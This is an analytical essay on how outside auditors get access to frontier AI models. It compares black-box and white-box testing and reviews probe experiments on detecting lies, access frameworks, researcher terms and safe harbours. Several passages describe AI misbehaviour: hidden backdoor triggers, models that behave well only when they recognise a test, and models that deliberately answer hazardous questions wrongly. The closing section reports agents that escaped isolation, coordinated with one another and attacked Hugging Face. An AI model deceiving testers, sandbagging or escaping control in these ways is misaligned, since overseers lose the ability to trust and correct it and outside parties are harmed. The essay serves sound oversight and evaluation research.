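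Researchers draw the boundaries between grades of access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box. OpenAI sold fine-tuning of GPT-4o to customers who never saw its weights, which is how outsiders discovered emergent misalignment. A report that mentions only "grey-box access" therefore omits important details, such as whether testers could fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues want auditors to state exactly what they could see and do.

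They also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any analysis they like on the model but can't copy its weights. This would address the most serious of the security objections, but not all of them. Charnock and colleagues note that even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, such as the size of its layers.

### The case against relying on outputs

Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave whenever five particular words appear in a row. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰ possible five-word sequences, and trying them all at a million a second would take about three million years. Black-box testers have to guess which inputs to try, and Casper and colleagues cite research showing that guessing is an unreliable way to find hidden triggers and ways around safeguards.

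White-box testers can use gradients to guide the search. A gradient shows how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. The tester adds some random tokens to a request that the model refuses, calculates which replacements would make a harmful answer more likely, swaps them in and repeats. The search can get stuck, so finding nothing doesn't prove that the model is safe, but it is better evidence than finding nothing by guesswork.

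Casper and colleagues also argue that black-box testers can't study the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks every dangerous answer, the tester learns little about the model behind it, and anyone who stole the weights would have that model without the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Google took the opposite view in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave testing of inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

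Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make a better case for black-box testing. It works on models of any design, carries less risk for the company and is easy to repeat. They also say the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, whereas a gradient search may produce a nonsense string that no user would type. But the guarantee holds only if the tester gets the same system as the public and that system behaves the same under testing as in ordinary use. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, which is consistent with the claim that it is insufficient.

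### A hidden objective

Few experiments have compared testers with different access to the same model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. According to a summary by Goyal and colleagues, testers with access to the weights and training data discovered the objective, while the team limited to an API did not.

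Only one team was limited to an API, so it may have failed because of bad luck or a poor choice of methods. The other teams had both the weights and the training data, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. A team might have found the objective in the training data without looking at the weights. The organisers also planted the objective on purpose, and one that arises by accident may leave less obvious evidence in the data.

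### Replacing auditors with small networks

Goyal and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, using small neural networks in place of human auditors. This let them repeat the same audit with different resources, and they did so more than 70,000 times for one of their three tasks alone. For each task, they:

1. chose something for the auditor to measure or detect in a target model;
2. trained a probe, a small network that takes whatever the auditor can see and gives an answer;
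3. varied the auditor's access, the number of queries and the size of the probe;
4. scored every probe on cases it hadn't seen in training;
5. drew lines connecting the combinations of resources that gave equal scores.

| | Fairness gap | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
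| Least access | A yes-or-no prediction | A yes-or-no prediction | The text of the reply |
| Next step | The raw score behind it | The raw score behind it | A summary of token probabilities |
| Most access | All three hidden layers | All three hidden layers | Hidden layers at six depths |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
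| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

Hidden layers are the layers between a model's input and output. Auditors first saw the ones nearest the output, then worked inward, keeping access to everything they had already seen.

The size of the probe, which Goyal and colleagues call "compute", has little to do with the shortage of compute at universities. Even their largest probe is tiny. The main runs for all three tasks took about 3,700 GPU-hours, well within the allocation from one of the UK's Gateway awards. The results can't show whether an auditor could make up for poor access by running a frontier agent for longer.

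### Fairness: more queries help most

The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|,

where f(x) is the model's prediction for person x, A is the person's group and E is the average. Suppose an auditor asks a loan model about 50 people from each group, and it approves 30 from one and 22 from the other. The estimated gap is |0.60 − 0.44| = 0.16.

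With so few people, the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.19, so the true gap could be zero. Four times as many queries would halve the margin. Access to the model's internals is less useful because the gap depends only on the model's outputs.

The experiment led to the same conclusion. With moderately large probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Increasing probe size cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, but some of that gain came from how the researchers built the probes. At 100 queries, the three smallest probes had only one or two neurons in each layer, too few to make much use of that much data.

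### Swapped answers: access is decisive

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answers a query with the model's response to a different input. A company might do this to make a biased model look fair. The score for this task, AUROC, is the chance that the probe rates a random swapped answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

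Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, however many queries they made. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the layer nearest the input keeps information about the query that later layers lose. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

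These gains bring the average to roughly 0.69, which means many auditors with full access still missed a lot. That average includes auditors who made only one query per model.

How much access matters also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues chose substitute inputs that reversed the model's prediction but gave similar confidence. When they instead used the nearest input with the opposite prediction, almost every swap could be caught from the raw score alone.

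### Lies: one hidden layer brings most of the gain

For the third task, the team used *Liars' Bench*, a collection of true and false replies from language models. In some cases, the models were instructed to deceive the user about simple facts. When asked whether Bishkek was the name of a city, for example, Llama replied that it was a traditional Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe was given the question and reply but not the instruction to lie.

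The table gives average AUROC across the four models for the largest probe.

| What the auditor sees | 100 replies | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| The above and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The above and five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Most of the gain came from access to the hidden layer near the output. An auditor with that access did better with 100 replies than an auditor without it did with 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

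This comparison probably exaggerates how much an auditor needs internal access, because the black-box probe was very crude. It received a compressed count of the words in each reply and could not look up whether Bishkek was a city. *Liars' Bench* identified the lies without looking inside the models, by asking the same questions under neutral instructions and checking whether the model could answer correctly. A human auditor with black-box access could do the same.

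The white-box probe may also have had an unfair advantage. Goyal and colleagues recorded the hidden layers while each model processed the whole conversation, including the instruction to lie. They acknowledge that the probe may partly have learned to detect this instruction.

Probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't seen in training. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new settings, a user with a stated harmful purpose asked a multiple-choice question about a hazardous subject, and the model lied by choosing an answer it didn't believe. AUROC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. Safety testers would especially want to catch this kind of lie, since a model that deliberately gets dangerous questions wrong looks safer than it is. However, the replies were single letters, so the probe had very little text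 to judge from.

When the probes had access to hidden layers, training them on more examples made them slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies. In the multiple-choice setting, access to hidden layers also reduced the score. A probe with more information can learn more about the particular lies in its training set, and what it learns may not apply to other lies.

### Exchange rates between resources

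An exchange rate shows how much of one resource makes up for having less of another. In the lie task, an auditor with one hidden layer and 1,000 replies scored 0.97, the same as an auditor with six hidden layers and 300 replies. At that score, about three times as much data made up for having five fewer layers.

The number of extra replies needed to make up for missing hidden-layer access varies between models. For Mistral, 3,000 replies without hidden layers were about as useful as 180 replies with one, a ratio of roughly 17 to one. For Qwen, 3,000 replies without hidden layers scored 0.88, while 100 replies with one scored 0.98, so no amount of data in the experiment made up for the missing access. In the swapped-answer task, extra queries did not help auditors who saw only the prediction.

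This gives companies and auditors something to negotiate over. A company that refuses to show hidden layers could offer free queries instead, and for a fairness audit that might serve the auditor better. But the rates are unlikely to hold for frontier models. The small classifiers took five numbers as input and learned from artificial data. In the first two tasks, the researchers also trained each probe on over a thousand such models with known answers, which no auditor of a real company would have. The language models were real and fairly large, but they were open models tested mainly on one kind of lie.

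Better methods could also change the rates. Goyal and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with given resources, so a better black-box method might close gaps that only internal access closed in their experiment.

### Access also means information and time

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: the model, information about it and the time to test it. They combine these into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

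| Level | The model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs and private reasoning, including from versions without safety training or filters | Hidden instructions, tools, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Token probabilities, fine-tuning and the responses of filters | Settings, descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
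| AL3 | Activations, gradients and direct access to filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports, design of the software around the model | More than 20 business days |

Even AL1 offers far more access than a public API. An academic who tests a model after release falls into Charnock and colleagues' category of "no external access before deployment". A version without safety training is especially useful for testing what a model could do if its safeguards failed. With the public version, a tester may be unable to tell whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or is refusing to use it.

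Information from the company can also make up for what an outside tester misses. The company may only confirm that the tester's results agree with its own, as OpenAI did for METR. Full internal reports would let METR see whether OpenAI had tested the model properly.

Charnock and colleagues say these three parts don't seem to be substitutes for one another, which appears to conflict with the exchange rates. But they also suggest that a company could partly offset a short deadline by giving testers token probabilities, which would let them get a precise result from fewer runs. According to both papers, some substitution is possible, but some faults will stay hidden without the right access.

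In January 2026, AL2 was considered within reach of frontier companies. AL3 was more speculative, because outside evaluators hadn't tried white-box testing on a closed model. The evidence that white-box testing finds more faults came from open models.

### How long testers get

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Testers often get much less. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack lasted six days.

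Testers need time to correct their own mistakes. If one round of testing takes three working days, including reading the results and fixing broken tasks, a week allows one full round and 20 working days allow six. If the model fails every task and there is no time for a second round, the tester may not know whether the model or the test was at fault. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or build software suited to the model.

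A longer period can delay a release, and company staff have to support the testers throughout. The developer may also change the model during those 20 days, leaving the testers with results for a version that nobody will use. Testing the final version avoids this problem, but there is usually little time between finishing a model and releasing it.

### What an audit could rule out

Brundage and colleagues start from how confident an auditor can be in their conclusions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with cost estimates that they describe as very uncertain.

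| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, limited internal information | Skills that are hard to bring out, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Grey-box access, internal documents, interviews | Faults in areas the auditors didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
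| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | White-box access to every model, continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Inspections at short notice, tamper-evident records, checks on hardware | Completely new ways of cheating |

They recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if investment began soon. Even the cheapest audit costs more than a machine with eight A100s, so a university group is more likely to contribute to an audit as a specialist than to run one alone.

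The similar recommendations in these papers aren't independent evidence. Stephen Casper worked on the 2024 case against black-box audits and both 2026 frameworks. Several members of the larger teams also work for organisations that test models and would benefit if companies had to provide more access. That doesn't make their technical arguments wrong, but the cost and readiness estimates need checking by someone with less at stake.

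### Models that outsiders never see

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of one system can lead to wrong conclusions about the company. A developer may have research models, early versions for business partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than its public product. Evaluators with complete access to the released model would learn nothing about a riskier one that only employees use.

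Testing just before release also comes too late to prevent harm from models a company is already running internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after escaping a test environment, and METR's investigators couldn't query the main model involved. Outside evaluators would have to start checking such models before a company let them act on its own computers.

Compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company has available with the amount its known projects used, could help auditors find models the company hasn't mentioned. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its records explain only 60 million. At the speed assumed earlier for the frontier training run, the unexplained 12 million would amount to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train Llama 2-70B about 20 times. The gap might be due to idle chips or poor records,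 but the auditors would know to ask about it. Brundage and colleagues say this kind of accounting is technically difficult, so less thorough audits will probably have to accept the company's figures.

A company can also change a released system after the audit, for example by adding a tool, relaxing a filter or sending some requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to confirm that the system they tested is the one in use, and to withdraw their conclusions when it changes too much.

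### The software around the model

Charnock and colleagues note that two testers with the same model can get very different results if they run it with different software. For example, an agent might complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks in a standard setup used for all companies' models, but 95% with its own developer's software, which helps it keep track of a long task by controlling which earlier steps it can still see.

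The standard setup is fairer for comparing models, but a tester who wants to know the most a model can do needs the better setup. Reporting only the 60% result would badly understate the danger. White-box access wouldn't fix this error, because the difference comes from the software around the model.

Under Charnock and colleagues' framework, testers receive a list of the model's tools at AL1 but don't learn the design of the software that runs an agent until AL3. That seems too late, because for an agent the design could matter more than the activations and gradients also offered at AL3, and a company could share it without exposing the weights.

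### Models that recognise a test

More queries and better software won't correct a result if the model behaves differently whenever it notices a test. Suppose it misbehaves in a fraction m of real cases, recognises a fraction r of tests and always behaves well in those. The tester will measure a rate of

(1 − r) × m.

If m is 1% and r is 90%, the measured rate will be 0.1%, a tenth of the real rate. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

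Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, questioned whether the model's low rate of deception was due to its awareness of the tests, according to Charnock and colleagues. A model may recognize a test from obvious signs, such as an invented company or a task that seems designed to tempt it. Black-box testers can make their tasks more realistic, but they can't easily tell whether they have succeeded.

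Reading the model's private reasoning helps if the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested, but it may not. White-box testers could look for a pattern in the activations that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress it by steering and see whether the model behaves worse. They would need to check that steering hadn't damaged the model in some other way. The lie probes failed on new kinds of lies, and a pattern found in one set of tests may likewise be missing from the next. Records of real use would provide a separate check, because they show how the model behaves when nobody is testing it.

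## On what terms can academics test company models?

Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research agree on terms of access with a developer before they begin testing. Most academics who test a closed model have no such agreement. They open an account like any other customer, so the developer's standard contract determines what they may do with the model.

### Opening an account

Researchers can buy API access without contacting Anthropic first, according to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), but company terms can restrict tests that look like misuse. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to reverse engineer the service or "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Testing whether users can get past a model's safeguards requires trying to get past them, so the agreement, read literally, prohibits a good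 deal of safety research.

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban and also forbid automated extraction of output. These terms cover ChatGPT itself, so a researcher studying the product the public uses, with its hidden instructions and filters, would have to type every prompt by hand.

If a customer breaks the services agreement, OpenAI can suspend the account. It promises reasonable efforts to warn the customer first, but can act without warning where necessary. The customer could also owe money. The agreement normally protects each side from claims for indirect losses such as lost profits, but not if the customer breaks the restrictions on use. A separate clause limits total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. Researchers bypass safeguards deliberately, so a lawyer could argue that the limit doesn't apply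 to them.

These clauses describe what OpenAI could do, which may be very different from what it usually does. Academics have published dozens of ways to get past companies' safeguards. A researcher is probably much more likely to be suspended than sued, but a suspension can still stop the work and any other project that uses the account.

### Free credits

Both companies give researchers free API credits. The table combines the Anthropic page with OpenAI's programme description and OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*.

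| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Safety, fairness, misuse, effects on society | Safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority |
| Usual award | Up to $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Applications reviewed | Every three months | Every month |
| Credits expire | After 12 months | Not stated |
| Models | Public models only | Public models only |
| Exemption from usage rules | No | No |
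| Publication | Research papers welcome, but OpenAI may act on those about security or misuse | No rule stated |

A thousand dollars pays for 100,000 short questions at one cent each, but far fewer agent tests. AISI estimated that one attempt at a simulated network attack with Claude Opus costs $85, so the same budget would cover 11 attempts. If all 11 failed, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 24%.

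The wait can also be long. A researcher who applies to OpenAI in April has to wait for the June review, and successful applicants receive their credits four to six weeks after that review ends, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. By then the company may have released a newer model. Researchers who move to another university can't take the credits with them. Anthropic decides faster, but it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and doesn't reply to the ones it rejects.

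Neither programme's page asks researchers to submit their papers for approval, which is better than the partnerships Strauss and colleagues described. But OpenAI reserves the right to take "appropriate actions to protect our users" when a paper concerns security or misuse. This could mean fixing the flaw or closing the researcher's account, and the policy doesn't say which. The services agreement also bars both sides from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. Read literally, that could stop academics from naming OpenAI as a funder, even though most journals require authors to disclose their funding.

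Anthropic sometimes gives researchers access to retired models too, which they request through a separate form and pay for at normal prices. This can help anyone who wants to repeat an old study.

### Special permission

Researchers who receive credits are still subject to the usage rules. Anthropic acts when an organisation's rate of forbidden prompts crosses a threshold, and a study made up entirely of harmful requests would have a rate close to 100%. Anthropic also advises research programmes with many members to share one account, so one person's experiments could cause all their colleagues to lose access.

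Anthropic offers two ways around this. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption for them. Others can apply to a bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding ways past a model's safeguards. Exemptions are therefore easiest to get for researchers with existing ties to the company, and those investigating Anthropic without its help can apply only to the bounty programme.

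OpenAI has occasionally given outsiders early access. In December 2024 it invited safety researchers to apply to test forthcoming models, including o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) limited participants to safety research, forbade them to train any model on the outputs and allowed OpenAI to withdraw features without notice. The terms neither guaranteed nor restricted publication. Anthropic reserves its unreleased models for a small number of testing partners.

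OpenAI and Anthropic also run programmes for particular fields, and each company chooses who qualifies. Economists can ask for approved usage data through OpenAI's *Economic Research Exchange*. Anthropic gives verified life-science organisations specialised access for a year, or about six months for high-risk work.

### The university's own approval

Even with the company's approval, a researcher may need permission from their university. Anyone who accepts OpenAI's agreement on behalf of an organisation must confirm that they have the authority to do so, and a PhD student accepting it for a laboratory usually doesn't have that authority.

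In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) started with 15 programmes that give academics AI models or computing power, and kept the ten that had public terms, were open to new applicants and met her other criteria. Six belonged to OpenAI or Anthropic, three to universities or a consortium, and one was the NAIRR pilot, the American public computing programme. With help from AI, she coded their public documents twice, keeping the two passes separate.

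| Finding | Programmes, first pass | Programmes, second pass |
|---|---|---|
| States at least one condition for applicants | 9 | 9 |
| Doesn't state how long access lasts | 6 | 6 |
| Reports no measure of use or results | 7 | 7 |
| Doesn't state who is liable for how people use the access | 5 | 7 |
| Doesn't show a clear path from award to intended use without the university's help | 8 | 9 |

Lavinda expected to find many hidden conditions that only a university could meet. Both passes found just three across all ten programmes, and she reports that her hypothesis failed. The documents were mostly clear about who could apply but much vaguer about what happened after they applied.

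The last row is the weakest because it includes programmes coded as "possible" or "unclear". Only one programme was a definite case, and only in one pass. The two passes also gave the same answer for just five of the ten programmes. Lavinda measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance alone would produce 31% agreement here, so kappa is (0.50 − 0.31) ÷ (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement on liability was also low, at 0.36, but the passes agreed completely on how long access lasted. Both passes relied on AI, so they may have made some of the same mistakes, which kappa can't detect.

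Lavinda then described what happened at an unnamed American university after she was awarded a 25-seat workspace for a scientific team. Under the university's policy, staff were to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. She asked whether she and her supervised students could use the workspace with public or unrestricted scientific information. She received an automated receipt but had no decision eighteen days later, and she still had none when she published the paper.

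This single case, reported by the person who was waiting, shows that an award can get stuck but not how often, and 18 days may be normal for a university office. Lavinda was also asking to use AI for ordinary science. A safety researcher might need permission to use a university account to ask a model for cyberattack instructions, which would probably take longer to approve.

Universities could fix much of this by publishing who makes the decision, what evidence they need and how long it takes. The University of Maryland already explains its routes for getting Claude. Lavinda also wants companies to report how many awards people use, how long they take to start and whether they are still working after a fixed period such as 90 days.

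### Safe harbours

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks developers to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer wouldn't take legal action against good-faith researchers who followed its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it wouldn't suspend those researchers' accounts for their testing. Researchers need both, since a company that has promised not to sue can still end a project by closing an account. To decide who qualifies, companies could let trusted universities or non-profits approve accounts, or they could explain suspensions and give researchers a fair way to appeal.

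The team's evidence of harm comes largely from informal discussions with one another and with colleagues. They describe researchers who wait for someone else to go first, choose milder tests than they would like, or share sensitive findings only with close contacts. They also cite an article, co-written by a team member, about companies suspending researchers' accounts without warning or appeal. This shows the risk is real, but nobody knows how often companies suspend researchers or how many studies never start. For legal threats, the team relies on examples from social media research and computer security.

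In 2022 the US Department of Justice made a similar promise, saying it would no longer bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, for good-faith security research, as CyberScoop reported. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account. It is also unclear how far it covers tests that have little to do with security, such as tests of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm.

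Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, took the safe harbour proposal to American policymakers. None of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a February 2025 summary of the 2024 paper. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research that any developer could adopt (HackerOne, 2026). It is unclear whether any frontier developer has adopted it.

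OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with researcher programmes, have adopted parts of the safe harbour idea. According to OpenAI's *Terms & policies*, the company has a vulnerability disclosure policy that defines good faith. OpenAI also lets suspended researchers appeal through its help centre. Anthropic has a bounty and exemptions for collaborators. But both companies still hold academics to the ordinary usage rules, so neither offers a general technical safe harbour.

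### Reporting a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw also has to work out whom to tell. Freedom to Tinker reported that Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind told an October 2024 workshop that software security had rules for this, but that when he found AI flaws he just wrote a paper and posted it online. A flaw in a developer's API may also affect every business that has built a product on that API.

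In 2025 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone affected. A prototype followed a year later. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, including nine from AI developers and other technology companies. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. Google defined four kinds of prompt attack but accepted reports of only three through its vulnerability programme. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

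FLARE-AI is a single form for reporting flaws, with six required fields. Users select the kind of flaw they found, see only the questions that apply, and can send the finished report to several developers and databases at once. They can also download it instead and contact companies themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all helped to develop the form, so flaw reporting has made more progress with developers than the technical safe harbour has. It also requires less of them, since they can ignore the reports they receive.

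Some tests remain legally risky whatever a company promises. Possessing images of child sexual abuse can be a crime even for someone who was testing whether a model would produce them. Attaching the images to a report could break the law again, and only one of the 12 systems gave any guidance about such material.

### When misuse looks like research

Companies worry that criminals would claim to be researchers if doing so protected their accounts. They also worry about competitors, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to catch Chinese companies that collect a model's answers in order to copy it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Someone copying a model this way can look much like an academic running a large evaluation, since both send huge numbers of varied prompts.

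When most applicants are impostors, even a fairly good identity check can admit more impostors than researchers. Suppose 1,000 people ask for an exemption and only 50 are real researchers. If the check accepts 90% of the researchers and 5% of the impostors, it lets in 45 researchers and about 48 impostors. If it accepted only 1% of the impostors, it would let in about ten of them.

Companies could let universities approve researchers' accounts, because universities already know who works for them. OpenAI checks applicants' institutions to prevent fraud, but a university could also confirm that the project is genuine. Universities might refuse if approval made them liable for what the researcher did, and many of the programmes that Lavinda studied leave liability unclear.

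A company can exempt researchers from suspension without switching off the model's safeguards. Someone posing as a researcher would still have to get past them, but would have unlimited attempts. The company could reduce this danger by continuing to monitor exempt accounts and by excluding a few subjects, such as biological weapons, from the exemption. Researchers on those subjects would still need individual approval.

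### Taking part without control

Researchers can have full permission to take part in a test and still have little control over it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes design authority, which means deciding what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computers, data, funding and model access that the test needs. Combining the two gives four arrangements. The last column of the table, which is not from the study, applies them to a well-funded university.

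| Arrangement | Design | Infrastructure | Example from the study | At a rich university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, or shared | Others | African hospitals supply scans for a study in Barcelona | Academics label answers for a company's test |
| Dependent innovation | Evaluator | Others | Uhura tests closed models in six African languages | A laboratory tests a closed model through an API |
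| Constrained independence | Evaluator | Evaluator, at least partly | South African universities build SAfriSenti, a collection of labelled tweets | A laboratory tests an open-weight model on its own GPUs |
| Execution without design | Others | Evaluator | The EU's AI Office runs tests that other institutes designed | A computing centre runs a government's test |

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African projects from 2022 to 2025. They classified four as extractive collaboration, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence. Only two, SAfriSenti and a speech recognition study by the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI, achieved high independence. Neither needed much money, since Sunbird used about 20 GPU-hours and SAfriSenti had no dedicated funding. But neither tested a closed frontier model, so they didn't need a developer's permission.

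Part of this result follows from the definitions. Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, so, as they acknowledge, projects without control of their infrastructure were bound to score lower. Their coding also seems inconsistent. They define credits from a provider as partial control, but they recorded three projects that relied on such credits as having no control.

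They also examined three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes, whose only African member was Kenya. In the second test, in February 2025, Singapore ran two models in ten languages and wrote the scoring guide, while Kenyan staff marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In the third, that July, Kenya also created ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which Singapore ran on its own platform and scored under its own framework. The automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were therefore well placed to notice the errors, but they had little control over the scoring.

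Both models in the February test had open weights, so no company was stopping Kenya from running them. National income doesn't fully explain why Kenya didn't, because Canada didn't run any models either, according to the published reports. The reports don't show whether the two countries wanted to run them. Kenya and Canada may have agreed to specialise in languages, and a report written mainly by the leading institutes may leave out some of what the others did.

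The framework's account of control fits rich universities quite well. A Stanford laboratory and the team behind Uhura can both choose their own questions, but either can lose access to a closed model if its developer closes their account or retires the model. Adan and colleagues note that few academic evaluations anywhere would meet all the minimum conditions in AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluation.

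The framework works less well as a measure of how much a group can do. A laboratory with a million dollars for API calls and one with a single $1,000 award would both count as dependent innovation. The richer one could test a rare failure thousands of times, hire a lawyer to read the contract and switch to another developer's model if it lost access. It might also have former students at the company who could help it get an exemption. Adan and colleagues plan to study evaluators in high-income countries next, which should show whether the framework needs a category for these differences.

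They want developers to offer renewable access that lasts several years. They list the length of OpenAI's awards as undisclosed, but OpenAI states that credits last 12 months and that it won't extend them. A group that wanted to monitor one harm for five years would therefore have to win at least five awards or pay for the tests itself.

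## How independent are evaluators who work inside the companies?

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for a period, using its internal models and records, so they avoid many of the obstacles in a customer's contract. In return, the developer usually has a say in who comes in, what they study and what they leave out of their report.

### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented case began after agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI let in three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to communicate, and roughly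 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked.

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. It invited the investigators back for two days in early August, when they had questions about how it had compiled the data, and for another two in mid-August, after they had pointed out gaps. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped, and together they contained about 1,300 different transcripts.

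If the investigation had ended on schedule, the investigators would have seen just over a fifth of those transcripts, chosen by a method likely to miss agents that had talked to the others without attacking anyone. They would also have misread some of the transcripts they had, because until the third visit they thought a word in many of the agents' messages referred to a stage of a project, when it was an agent's name.

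The investigation covered seven agreed questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. It left out earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they joined forces, but that question was also out of scope. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI deactivated the model after the attack, so the investigators couldn't query it, and removed some details of the model's training from the report. The report is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of why they were inclined to do it, and anyone trying to judge OpenAI's next model would want to know both.

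Nobody could have read all the material in six days. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years to read them all. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and sometimes took a while to notice its mistakes. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators didn't catch it lying to them, but they couldn't rule out that it had.

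### What the investigators said about their own independence

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. For example, it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning, while the investigators' version for OpenAI had more than a hundred. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they said so. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

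METR relies on good relationships with companies, and the investigators knew that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They wrote in a footnote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting, editing and redacting the report, but they stood by their conclusions.

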